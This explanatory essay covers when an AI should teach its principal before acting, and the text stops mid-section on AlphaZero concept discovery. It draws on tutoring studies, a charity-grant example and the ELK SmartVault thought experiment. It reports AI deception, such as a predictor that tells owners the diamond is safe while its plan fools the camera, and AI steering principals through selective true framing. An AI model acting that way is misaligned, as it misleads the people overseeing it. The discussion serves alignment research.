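# Teaching a human principal until they can decide: costs and limits

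## When an AI asks a question its principal cannot yet answer

AI systems increasingly book travel, rewrite software and spend money on people's behalf, usually on instructions that leave a lot out. A system that cannot tell what its user wants can guess, or it can stop and ask. Since the mid-2010s researchers have studied that choice using assistance games, in which a person and a machine both work towards the person's goal but only the person knows what it is. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, call that person the human principal. The term covers any person or group, such as a board of trustees, on whose behalf an AI acts and whose decision it should follow.

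The model assumes, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states outright, that the human knows the objective and the robot does not. If so, the human can answer every sensible question the robot asks. In practice, people often cannot. *Asking What Matters* (2026), on AI agents that write software, gives the example of asking a typical user about the internal state of a cache manager. The answer might be very useful, but the user cannot supply it. The agent could find that missing fact by inspecting the cache. It is harder to resolve a question about what the principal wants when the principal does not know enough to have a view. One remedy is for the AI to teach the principal the knowledge and skill they need to judge the question themselves, whichever way they then decide.

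Suppose the director of a small health charity has $55,000 to give away and uses an AI system to arrange the grants. One programme has a 99 per cent chance of saving 10 lives. Another has a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,200. The odds come from a puzzle in Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization*. The budget is based on *Our Top Charities* by the charity evaluator GiveWell, which puts the cost of saving a life with malaria nets at about $5,500, so $55,000 would save about 10. The second programme saves more people on average, 12 against 9.9, but it has a 99 per cent chance of saving nobody.

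The AI has all of these figures but has no idea how the director would weigh a near-certain small good against a slim chance of a large one, so it tells her that and asks her to decide. This is a disclosed question, which is a question about what the principal wants that the AI cannot settle itself and openly puts to them. The director cannot answer it because she has never had to compare grants like these, and "1 per cent of 1,200" sounds to her like 1,200 lives on some days and like nothing on others.

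People also get stuck on everyday choices. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater with an AI's help. Each person was asked ten questions about features such as neckline and material, and could answer, ask to see examples, or ask for a technical explanation. No one answered all ten without first asking for examples or an explanation. Participants stated a preference in 85 per cent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 per cent after an explanation. The researchers counted any written preference as a success, so these figures don't show whether people would keep to their preferences.

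The same researchers tested five language models on simulated shoppers who started out equally unsure. In the median conversation, the models asked between six and ten questions and gave no explanations, even though their instructions summarised the theory about which features need explaining. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led shoppers to the right item 94.3 per cent of the time when it had their full preferences from the start, and 27.6 per cent of the time when it had to learn them through conversation. Newer models have since surpassed these five and may explain more readily.

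### Facts and weighing

Part of what the director lacks is information that doesn't depend on what she cares about, and the AI can supply it. It can tell her how often each programme fails, where the 1 per cent estimate comes from and how uncertain it is. It can also show her by arithmetic that a charity making one such bet will almost certainly see it fail, while a charity making a hundred independent bets of the same kind has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

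No fact settles how much a small chance of a great good should count. A director who goes by average lives saved will pick the long shot, but if she treats a 1 per cent chance as though it were less than about 0.83 per cent, she will pick the sure programme. Nor do facts settle how she should treat odds that nobody is confident of, or whose achievement she cares about. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *On the desire to make a difference*, distinguishes wanting things to go well from wanting to have made the difference oneself, where the difference is how things go if one acts compared with how they go if one does nothing. The director may never have noticed that she could want one without the other. If she wants to have made the difference herself, she will find a 99 per cent chance of having made none much harder to bear.

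In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for AI agents in customer service. They argue that only the user can supply an unstated preference, while the agent should look up facts about the world itself. In 19,022 steps from a benchmark of simulated retail and airline tasks, 89.1 per cent of the cases concerned facts about the world and 10.9 per cent concerned the user. The policy is sensible for changing a flight, but it doesn't solve the director's problem, because she needs to know some of the facts herself before she can weigh anything, and looking them up leaves them with the AI.

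An observer would also find it hard to tell the two apart in real choices. In *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving*, Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes (2022) let 1,506 people in the UK give a small sum either to a charity with reliable results, such as one distributing bed nets, or to one working on an unlikely disaster, such as nuclear war. About 36 per cent gave anything, and 84.7 per cent of those donors chose the reliable charity. Donors who chose the long shot also tended to rate it as having more impact (a correlation of 0.42), so the split may partly reflect disagreement about facts, which teaching could address, and not only a dislike of long shots.

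Understanding, in the sense that matters for the director's decision, is the ability to apply what she was taught to a new case without help, and this can be tested. Rethink Priorities' puzzle supplies a good new case, a third grant with a 3 per cent chance of saving 1,200 people and a 1 per cent chance of causing 1,800 deaths, where neither figure is certain. A director who understands can work out that this grant saves 18 lives on average, more than either of the others, and can see that it could also cause many deaths and that the average depends on uncertain figures. Felt understanding is her own rating of how well she understands, and it may be high even if she gets the third grant wrong.

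### When teaching pays

Teaching takes up the director's time, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Decision theorists of the 1960s used the term "value of information" for how much learning something first can be expected to improve a decision. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI assistants. Its agent asks a question only if the expected improvement in the final decision outweighs the user's time and effort. Across four kinds of task, from guessing games to online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) predicts that people decide whether to ask in much the same way, with uncertainty mattering most when a wrong action would have serious consequences.

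One can get a budget for teaching from the same reasoning. Let q0 be the chance that a choice made now is one the director would stand by, and q1 the chance after teaching. L is the loss from a wrong choice, T the minutes of teaching and w the value of one of her minutes. Without teaching, the expected loss is (1 − q0) × L. With teaching it is (1 − q1) × L, plus w × T for the time. Teaching lowers the total when

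(q1 − q0) × L > w × T.

L is hard to estimate because it depends on how the director would weigh the two programmes, which is still in doubt. If she cares about average lives saved, mistakenly choosing the sure programme loses 2.1 lives on average, or about $11,550 at GiveWell's price per life. If the AI funds the long shot and she would on reflection think it reckless, she would probably count most of the $55,000 as lost. We can use the lower figure and assume that teaching raises the chance of a sound choice from 0.5 to 0.8 and that her time is worth $2 a minute. The teaching is then worth up to $3,465, or about 29 hours of her time. If a mistake would cost $50, the same improvement is worth up to seven and a half minutes.

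All of this depends on q1 − q0, the amount by which teaching raises the principal's chance of choosing well, which nobody observes directly. If teaching raises that chance by one percentage point instead of thirty, the 29 hours shrink to 58 minutes. If it doesn't raise the chance at all, teaching isn't justified however high the stakes are. An AI that estimates q1 from how confident the principal sounds will tend to teach for too long, because people can feel they understand more without choosing any better.

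### Alternatives to teaching

Teaching also has to work better than the alternatives, the simplest of which is for the AI to act on its best guess. Judging by Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes's donors, most people who have had no teaching prefer the sure programme, so the AI could guess that the director does too. Predicting this particular director's preference is harder. The experimenters measured participants' attitudes to risk with a small gambling task and their attitudes to unknown odds with bets on coloured balls in an urn, but neither measure predicted which charity a participant chose. The sums were under a pound, so this is weak evidence about large grants, but it suggests that an AI probably couldn't infer the director's answer from her other decisions about money.

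The AI could also choose something reversible, which reduces L. For the director, this might mean paying the first instalment of one grant and keeping back the rest. *Vision* (2026), on assistants that serve several users at once, suggests a reversible compromise when those users disagree. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, found that when users can easily correct an assistant after it acts, asking first often adds nothing. But someone has to see a mistake to correct it. In those experiments, a language model played the user, with the user's true intent written into its instructions, so it always had an answer and knew what to correct. The director has no such instructions and might not recognise a mistake.

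She won't learn much by trying, either. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person who finds out what they want by sampling the options while a robot helps. That works for restaurants, where the person learns something from every visit. But she would wait years to learn from long-shot grants, because only one in a hundred pays off.

Waiting makes sense if something is going to change, for instance if results from a trial of the riskier programme are due next month, but lives may be lost during the delay. The AI could instead consult a trustee who has thought hard about risk, or a written policy that the board once adopted. This saves the director time but replaces her judgment with someone else's, which is fine only if the charity is the principal and the board speaks for it. Where any of these options does better than choosing blind, its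 success rate should go into the rule as q0, because teaching has to improve on that rate.

### Four ways teaching can fail

Teaching a principal can take more time and effort than the decision justifies. It can also leave them believing they understand the question when they don't, or steer them toward a particular answer. And some questions can't be settled by information.

Studies of students using practice software give real figures for T, so the cost can at least be measured. Felt understanding is harder to detect because it looks like success from outside. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that a person who understands nothing can pass any check that requires only approval. Even the AI's opening question may make the director less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday choices, such as picking a flat or a smart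 lock, with recommendations from an assistant. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Some recommendations broke a requirement that the participant could see on the screen. People who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood them better, but they reviewed its answer for an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81 for the others. They also accepted 52 per cent of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39 per cent in the other group. They most often accepted faults in the part of the decision that a question had touched on. So a thoughtful question about risk could lead the director to check the risk figures less.

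An AI can steer its principal without saying anything false. "It will probably save nobody" and "it saves 12 people on average" are both true of the long shot, and a director who hears only one of them may well fund a different programme. Lumbroso describes explanations that look like information but really serve to win approval, and that cannot be identified from their wording alone. It is also hard to tell where teaching becomes persuasion, and it gets harder as the teacher gets better. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose language models that track what a user knows and teach accordingly, like a teacher whose success depends on the student's comprehension. They say that the approach suits cooperative models better than deceptive ones, and that it is hard to evaluate because the user's replies are part of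 the method. Detailed knowledge of what the director does not know is also what an AI would need to steer her.

She may also master every figure, get the third grant right, and still have no idea how much a 1 per cent chance should count. More facts would not raise q1, but some theory might. Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes gave one group of participants a short text on expected-value reasoning before they chose, but too few of them donated to tell whether it made a difference.

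Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence on a real decision, with an AI that discloses a question, teaches the principal and checks what they have learned before it acts. The sweater study comes closest. The ten cases below come from related settings, and each covers one part of the sequence, such as how fast students learn, how closely developers read what they approve, or what patients take in before they consent. Two are thought experiments about limits that no trial has reached. Most are analogies, because the teacher is often a person or a leaflet, and the learner's question often has a right answer, which the principal's may not.

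## Students with practice software and AI tutors: how fast people learn

Before an AI offers to teach the charity director, it needs to estimate how many minutes the teaching will take. The most detailed evidence comes from practice software in schools and colleges, which records every answer a student gives. *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) draws on 27 such datasets, with 1.3 million answers from 6,946 students. The courses ran from late primary school to college and covered maths, science and languages. Students had usually heard a lecture or read a text on the topic before practising.

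The researchers broke each course into small skills and counted practice opportunities for each one. A practice opportunity is one attempt at a task that needs a given skill, followed by feedback. The skills can be as narrow as the order of operations, which may count separately because a student who solves 2 × 8 − 30 by working from left to right may still get 30 − 2 × 8 wrong, where the multiplication has to be done before the subtraction. When a course could be divided into skills in several ways, the researchers used the division that best predicted students' answers.

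### How many attempts a skill takes

The researchers measured progress in log-odds rather than percentages, because going from 94 to 99 per cent correct is usually much harder than going from 65 to 70. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A student who is right half the time has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. At 65 per cent the log-odds are 0.62, and at 80 per cent, which the researchers treated as mastery, they are 1.39.

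The model assumes that every attempt adds the same amount of log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × n

Here p is the chance that the student answers correctly, n is the number of earlier attempts at that skill, a is the starting level and b is the learning rate. Both a and b have a typical value for the course, plus an adjustment for each student and another for each skill.

In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) refitted the same model and restated the main results. The typical student started at about 65 per cent and needed 7.24 attempts to reach 80. In log-odds, that is a rise from 0.62 to 1.39, or about 0.11 per attempt. A gain of that size adds 2.5 percentage points for a student at 65 per cent and about half a point for one at 95. The median learning rate across the datasets was slightly lower, at 0.09. The two rates differ because the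 original researchers calculated the number of attempts for each dataset and then took the median. The mean number of attempts was about 12, because a few courses took far longer than the rest.

Students differed mostly in how much they knew at the start. A student at the 25th percentile of starting knowledge needed about 13 attempts to reach mastery, and one at the 75th percentile needed about 4. When the researchers ranked students by learning rate instead, students at those percentiles needed 8 and 7 attempts. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, a study of more than 612,000 student interactions with chemistry software at two-year colleges, also found large differences in starting knowledge and almost none in learning rate.

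Learning rates varied more across skills than across students, with the middle half of skills spanning a range about seven times as wide as the middle half of students. If this carries over to the director, an AI planning her lesson should focus less on how quickly she learns than on which ideas she already knows and which of the others are hard.

### Disputes about the learning rate

Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, repeated the analysis on more than 15,000 students using MATHia, a maths program made by their employer, Carnegie Learning. They too found that students improved at similar rates. The rates were much higher, between 0.16 and 0.48 per attempt depending on the topic, which is enough for a student to improve from 65 to 80 per cent in two to five attempts.

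Students learn some other skills much more slowly. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* studied Chinese classrooms, where pupils practising musical pitches began at 65.6 per cent correct, almost exactly where Koedinger's typical student did. By the thirtieth attempt at the same pitch they had reached only 72.7 per cent. Even that figure may overstate the typical pupil's progress, because the pupils still practising by then were a select group. So seven attempts is a middling figure for school subjects, and a particular idea could easily take two or thirty.

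A different complaint is that "similar learning rates" gives the wrong impression of how much teaching students need. In *Critique of Paper*, Justin Skycak compares two students from Koedinger's results. One starts at 75 per cent and reaches 80 after three or four questions, while the other starts at 55 per cent and needs 13. In log-odds, they gain 0.08 and 0.09 per question, so in the model they learn at about the same speed, though a teacher would say the first learned faster. Skycak, who taught an accelerated maths programme in California, argues that the starting level is misleading because it is measured after the lecture, so it combines what students already knew with how much they learned from the lecture.

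His evidence for this comes mostly from his own pupils. One got the top mark in an advanced calculus exam after about 400 practice problems, while a class of five averaged 3.6 out of 5 after about 4,000. Six pupils are too few to show how common such differences are, but the logical point doesn't depend on them. It also matters for the budget, because the director pays for attempts, and the number of attempts varied more than threefold between students with the same learning rate.

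Lee and colleagues found a more technical problem. The model fits a single straight line to each student's attempts, however many there were, but some students in these datasets practised a skill a handful of times and others hundreds of times. In one online college course, 16 per cent of the practice sequences contained 80 per cent of the answers. When the researchers kept only the first ten attempts at each skill, the median learning rate across 20 datasets rose from 0.088 to 0.126. The estimated spread between students' learning rates more than doubled in the typical dataset, while the spread in starting knowledge hardly changed.

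Lee and colleagues also split nine datasets into short and long sequences and fitted each part separately. In all nine, students in the short sequences seemed to learn faster. In one computer science course, the rate was 0.157 per attempt in sequences of up to ten and 0.013 in longer ones. This may be partly because people learn most in their first few tries. It may also be because software lets students stop once they have mastered a skill, so the long sequences come from those who are stuck. Lee and colleagues conclude only that these data can't settle whether students learn at very different speeds.

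For a short lesson, the rate over the first ten attempts is probably the better guide. At that rate, 0.126, going from 65 to 80 per cent takes about six attempts instead of seven, so the planning figure still holds. The claim that everyone learns at nearly the same pace is less well supported.

### What AI tutors add on the day

Most of this software gave prewritten hints. A language model can respond to a student's particular mistake, which might reduce the number of attempts needed or help the student learn more from each one. Human tutors set a high standard for comparison. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reviews research in which tutoring programmes raise test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, enough to move a median pupil to about the 62nd percentile.

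The most striking result for AI comes from a Harvard physics course, where Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave undergraduates one lesson in a well-run classroom with plenty of student participation and one with an AI tutor built for the course, in random order. Oreopoulos and Low report that students learned roughly twice as much with the AI. Students were tested immediately after the lesson, so the results are weak evidence of retention, which is what a learner can still do after a delay and without the teaching tool.

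*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) compared an AI tutor with human tutors among 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. When a pupil got the first question in a maths unit wrong, the platform gave either a written hint or an online chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or Google's LearnLM model. A person checked each message the model drafted before sending it, and approved about three-quarters with little or no change.

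On a second try at the same question, 93 per cent of pupils succeeded after a chat with LearnLM, 91 per cent after one with a human tutor and 65 per cent after a hint. This is a weak test, because they had just been discussing that question. The opening question of the next unit is a better test, because pupils had to answer it before getting any help on it. They succeeded 66.2 per cent of the time after LearnLM, 60.7 per cent after a human tutor and 56.2 per cent after a hint. The 5.5-point advantage over human tutors is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The advantage over hints is much more certain. However, the delay before the next unit was not fixed and might have been short.

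The most common reason the people checking LearnLM's messages gave for changing a draft was pacing, because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after the pupil had had enough. One tutor described children who had got the answer, were asked to explore why it was right, and wanted to know if they could go. A busy charity director might also lose patience with such questions.

### A week, a term or a year later

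Gains are smaller when researchers wait before testing. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 6,000 pupils in Tennessee, aged roughly 11 to 14. Each pupil used a maths program for one lesson of about 50 minutes, then took a short test in class a week later without the teacher's help. The program gave half the pupils an AI tutor, which offered hints and talked them through their mistakes without giving the answer. The other half saw a worked solution whenever they made a mistake. Separately, the researchers set the program to hold back half the pupils until they had answered three questions in a row correctly, and called this the mastery condition.

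Everyone practised one of two topics and took a test on both, so the researchers could measure the effect of the practice itself. Among pupils with neither the AI nor the mastery rule, practice raised scores by about five percentage points per question. This small gain suggests that an hour may not be enough to teach an adult much.

The mastery rule led pupils to try 4.6 more questions on the first exercise, and raised the share who got three correct answers in a row by nearly 29 percentage points. But a week later they did no better than pupils who had been free to move on. A run of right answers can come from guessing, or from having just seen several similar questions. If an AI asks the director three questions straight after explaining something and she gets them all right, her answers are weaker evidence of understanding than they might seem.

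Adding the AI tutor to the mastery rule helped slightly. Pupils with both scored about three points higher on the first exercise a week later than pupils with the rule alone, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. They also worked more slowly. After a mistake, they were more likely to get the next question right but took longer to do so.

An AI tutor can also leave students worse off. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave one group of high-school maths students unrestricted access to GPT-4, a second group a version that guided them without giving answers away, and a third group no AI. According to Oreopoulos and colleagues' summary, both AI groups did better during practice, but on a later exam without AI, the unrestricted group scored lower than the group that had never had AI, and the guided group scored about the same as it. The unrestricted group had probably relied on GPT-4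 instead of thinking the problems through.

If the director had unrestricted help, an AI would work out any grant's average whenever she asked. She would get through the examples quickly and might feel well prepared. Trying the third grant from the earlier puzzle, which might save or kill many people, would then show whether she could do any of it alone.

The longest of these trials followed pupils for two school years. Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose year groups in 18 Tennessee middle schools to use Khan Academy, an online practice site, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. Pupils used it during the daily remedial maths sessions they already attended, and averaged about 30 minutes of practice a week. Other year groups kept their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and software. On the district's regular maths test, taken without an AI tutor, the programme raised scores by about 0.06 standard deviations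 over a school year, and by 0.08 in the second year. The larger gain would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. For pupils who stayed in the remedial sessions throughout the second year, the estimated gain was 0.14 standard deviations.

Each hour of practice added around 0.007 standard deviations, though the estimate is imprecise. At that rate, it would take about 40 hours to match an average tutoring programme. Earlier studies of Khan Academy without an AI tutor found similar returns per hour, so Khanmigo may have contributed nothing to the test results.

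A five-month Python course in Taiwan had a more encouraging result. Angel Chung and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania gave nearly 800 high-school students the same AI tutor, according to The Hechinger Report (2026), an American education news outlet. Half worked through a fixed series of problems from easy to hard. For the others, an algorithm chose each problem based on how they were doing. These students did better on the final exam, by what the researchers put at six to nine months of schooling, though Chung said the conversion into months was "not a perfect estimate".

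They also practised for about twice as long, around an hour per module compared with half an hour or less. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra work, and the researchers think greater engagement explains it. Since everyone had the AI tutor, the trial measured the effect of choosing the right problem and can't show whether the tutor was worth having. Complete beginners gained most, while students who already knew some Python did just as well with the fixed series.

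### When learners ignore the tutor

Khanmigo's modest results may be due more to how rarely pupils asked it for help than to how well it explained things. In the second year, 96 per cent of pupils sent it at least one message, but the typical pupil wrote to it in only 17 per cent of the exercises in which they made a mistake. Many messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions or clicks on a suggested prompt. Only about one in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but pupils wrote no more than before.

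Younger children used an AI reading tutor even less. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports trials in two American school districts, with 355 pupils in all. Schools were supposed to set aside two half-hour sessions a week. Nearly half the pupils working alone never opened the program. Including those pupils, the group averaged 2.2 minutes a week in one district and 5.2 in the other. Other pupils had a person beside them to encourage them, which added about one minute a week in the first district and four in the second. Their reading scores at the end of the year were no better.

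The models in these trials are older than the ones people use now. A newer one would probably explain fractions better, but that doesn't help a pupil who never asks. An AI acting for the director has one advantage, because she has a real decision to make and it can't go ahead without her. But she can also reply "just pick one", as many busy people would.

### Eighty-four minutes of the director's time

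Suppose the director needs six ideas to judge her two grants:

- how to work out the average number of lives a programme saves
- why the average can be far from the most likely result
- how the chance of at least one success grows over many bets
- what changes when the odds themselves are uncertain
- how to include possible deaths in the calculation
- how wanting things to go well differs from wanting to have made the difference oneself

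For each idea the AI explains it and then gives her short cases with feedback, such as a new pair of grants with different odds. If she is a typical learner she needs seven cases per idea. Allow two minutes for each. That figure is an assumption, though not a wild one, since the extra questions that the mastery rule imposed in Tennessee took pupils about a minute and a half apiece. Teaching her then takes

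6 × 7 × 2 = 84 minutes,

which costs $168 if a minute of her time is worth $2. It leaves out the time she spends reading the explanations.

To apply the earlier budget rule to this cost, suppose teaching raises her chance of choosing well from 0.6 to 0.8. With $500 at stake, the gain is 0.2 × $500 = $100, less than the lesson costs, so the AI should skip it. With $200,000 at stake, the gain is $40,000 and the lesson is worth it. The gain equals the cost when $840 is at stake. Her actual choice involves far more than that, since even the lower estimate of what a mistake would cost her is $11,550, which makes the lesson worth $2,310.

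Doubts about the learning rate make little difference to this answer, because the lesson costs far less than $2,310 whether she learns slowly or quickly. If she starts as far behind as Koedinger's weaker students and needs 13 cases per idea, the lesson takes 156 minutes and costs $312. If she learns as quickly as the MATHia students, it could take as little as 24 minutes.

The result depends on whether teaching adds 0.2 to the director's chance of a sound choice. The Tennessee pupils improved by only five points after a whole lesson. If her chance rose by the same amount, the lesson would pay for itself only when a mistake cost more than $3,360. A mistake on her grants would still cost more than that, but not by the enormous margin the first calculation suggested. The comparison with the pupils may be too pessimistic, because she can decide the same afternoon and doesn't have to remember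 the lesson for a week. However, she may need to remember it later if a trustee asks her to explain a grant to a programme that saved no lives.

Mastering each idea is also a lower standard than getting all of them right at once. Suppose a grant calls on all six ideas and her mistakes on them are independent. At 80 per cent on each, she would get all six right only 26 per cent of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself six times). To get all six right 80 per cent of the time, she would have to reach 96 per cent on each. At 0.11 per attempt, that would take about 24 attempts per idea, or nearly five hours in total, and longer if progress slows, as it seems to in Lee and colleagues' long sequences. An AI that has only 84 minutes would do better to find out which of the six ideas her decision depends on.

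Teaching time becomes a serious problem when questions are frequent. If the AI put twenty such questions to the director every week and taught her from scratch each time, she would spend 28 hours a week as a student. Many of the questions would share ideas, though, so if she learned about averages in March and still remembered them in April, she wouldn't need to learn them again. The AI could also test her before teaching, which is probably the easiest way to save time because people differ so much in what they already know. If she already knows four of the six ideas, the lesson shrinks to 28 minutes.

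### From school skills to questions of value

The school evidence applies best to the parts of the director's problem that have right answers. If she gets the average number of lives saved wrong, for example, an AI can tell her so and give her another case. Students who started using Koedinger's software just after a lecture got a third of the questions wrong, so an explanation alone would probably leave her making many mistakes on skills like that too.

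The director's conditions would be less favourable in some ways. In Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, one of the researchers points out that all their data come from systems in which students are actively engaged and get immediate feedback. Most were also taking a course, with a teacher and a timetable, while the director would be fitting the lesson in between meetings. But she is an adult who handles budgets for a living, and she may begin well above 65 per cent. No one has measured the learning rate of charity directors, so the 84 minutes is a rough guess based on other people.

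The larger gap is that these datasets don't measure how people learn to weigh options. The software marked every answer right or wrong, and the learning rate is how fast the share of right answers rises. When the director says that a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,200 people should count for less than a near-certainty of saving ten, nothing can mark her answer right or wrong. The AI can check that she knows what she is giving up, and it can show her other cases in which the same principle would have results she might not like. It can't predict how many of those cases she will need before she settles on a view, or whether she will settle on one.

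## Learning from an AI that knows more than any expert: a thought experiment and a chess study

The students in those trials were learning fractions, physics and Python, which people already know how to teach. But an AI might base its advice on something no human expert knows. Suppose the 1 per cent estimate for the charity director's riskier programme came from patterns in disease data that no epidemiologist had noticed. To teach her why the chance is 1 per cent, the AI would first have to put those patterns into terms a person can follow, and that might be slow, expensive or impossible.

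Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that teaching a human until they can decide could require too many resources. Their report for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make powerful AI safe, uses an imaginary vault to make the argument.

### The diamond in the SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. Its owners can watch the diamond through a camera but can't work the machinery themselves, so they train an AI to do it. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People mark the predicted videos in which the diamond looks safe, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted videos they would approve of.

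People can follow a simple plan, such as locking a door, but not one that sets off thousands of devices in a precise order. Such a plan might protect the diamond, swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look the same in every case. But to predict the video correctly, the predictor has to work out what happens in the room, so the information the owners need is somewhere inside the predictor.

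The owners could train the AI to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. But the AI could get all those cases right either by reporting what its predictor has computed or by reporting what a person watching the video would believe. The two methods give different answers only when the AI finds a trick that people would miss, which is when the owners most need the truth.

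### Teaching the owners more

Christiano, Cotra and Xu present their argument as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker looks for any plausible case, however unlikely, in which it fails. One proposal is to have AI systems teach people.

In this proposal, AI assistants help people learn more about the vault by suggesting hypotheses, explaining ideas and designing experiments. People then use what they have learned to run the vault in ways that would have fooled them before, and they record what really happened. The trainers add these harder cases to the training data. An AI that reports what an untaught person would believe gets some of them wrong, so the training pushes it towards honesty. The assistants might themselves be dishonest, but Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that they are honest and do their best.

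The breaker replies that the AI and the people learn in different ways. The predictor learns by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, in which a computer makes a huge number of small adjustments to the network's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Nobody has to understand the adjustments. People, by contrast, extend their knowledge by steps that make sense to them. There is no particular reason to expect both methods to need the same resources to reach the same knowledge, and for some knowledge gradient descent may need far fewer. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful AlphaFold might well take fewer resources than training a system that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

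So on a limited budget, the assistants can teach people only part of what the AI knows. An AI that reports what these better-taught people would believe will pass every test they can set. If it later finds a plan that fools the camera using something they never learned, such as an unfamiliar property of transistors that corrupts a computer's memory, it will tell them that the diamond is safe.

### Why the price decides the argument

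With enough computing power, people could perhaps learn what the predictor has learned. The breaker's counterexample still works because Christiano and colleagues want a method that takes only slightly more computation than training the same AI with no teaching. They set this limit because of competition. If an AI that people can question takes far more computation than an equally capable one that they can't, somebody will probably build the one that takes less.

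Suppose it costs $10 million to train the vault's AI without teaching anyone, and the builder may spend 10 per cent more. If explaining everything the predictor has learned would cost $50 million, the owners will still know far less than the predictor after the extra $1 million is spent. If it would cost $500,000, they can learn all of it and the counterexample fails. Christiano and colleagues claim only that the expensive case is plausible. That is enough to defeat a method that has to work in every case, but it doesn't show how often explanation is too expensive in practice.

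In a footnote, they say a defender could undermine the counterexample with a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. They didn't see how to make that argument, because a breaker can keep answering "no" whenever the defender suggests a way people might have learned some fact.

They also point out that understanding a finished model may be much quicker than discovering the same things from scratch. They imagine aliens handing us the program that simulates our universe. Working out its rules unaided might have taken civilisation tens of thousands of years, but we might manage it in a few years by watching the program run. They don't treat this as a solution, since they can't yet say how people would recognise the right interpretation of an unfamiliar model.

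### What a principal needs to know

If the AI truthfully tells the vault's owners that the diamond is gone, they can reject the plan without understanding any of its steps or learning how a thief got in. Christiano and colleagues focus on questions like this, which people already understand and which have clear answers. They think there is a good chance that truthful answers to such questions would be enough to use powerful AI safely.

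To decide a disclosed question, a principal often needs only facts like these. The director needs each programme's odds and possible effects, and some idea of how uncertain they are, but she doesn't need to understand the disease patterns behind the 1 per cent. Her lesson covers the same six ideas whether that figure came from a textbook or a discovery nobody else has made, so it needn't take longer to teach when the discovery is new.

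The vault argument does give her reason to doubt the figure. She could learn all six ideas, judge the third grant correctly and still choose badly because the AI had told her 1 per cent when its own calculations implied one in a million. Learning to weigh odds would not help her detect a false figure. She would need a separate reason to trust the AI's report, such as a record of earlier estimates that came true. But that record would cover only cases that people could check, and the vault's AI would also have a good record on such cases.

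Sometimes a principal also needs a new concept before the question makes sense. Christiano and colleagues mention people who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while their AI has a model based on viruses. The AI could tell them which of two measures would leave fewer people ill without mentioning viruses, but it could hardly ask them whether a laboratory should keep a virus sample. People might also not yet have the concepts they need to answer some questions of value, such as whether an alien form of life matters morally.

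Christiano and colleagues suggest that you could delegate such questions. You would use the AI's truthful answers about the near future to choose whom to trust with the decision, and by default you would choose yourself a day later. Whoever you chose would then choose someone in the same way, and after many rounds somebody might understand enough to judge. This is in effect a very long course of teaching, and it is useful only for decisions that can wait.

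### Extracting new ideas from AlphaZero

Chess allows a real test of whether people can learn from a machine that is better than all of them. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could predict many human chess concepts from activity inside its neural network. This is evidence against the most pessimistic view, that the machine's knowledge is wholly foreign to people, but it doesn't show whether people can learn what AlphaZero knows beyond those concepts.

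Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people did not already have. When the program considers a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, which we can call z. The researchers represented a concept as another list of the same length, v. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives v · z, which measures how strongly the concept is present. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it had considered and rejected. In outline, they then solved this problem:

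minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

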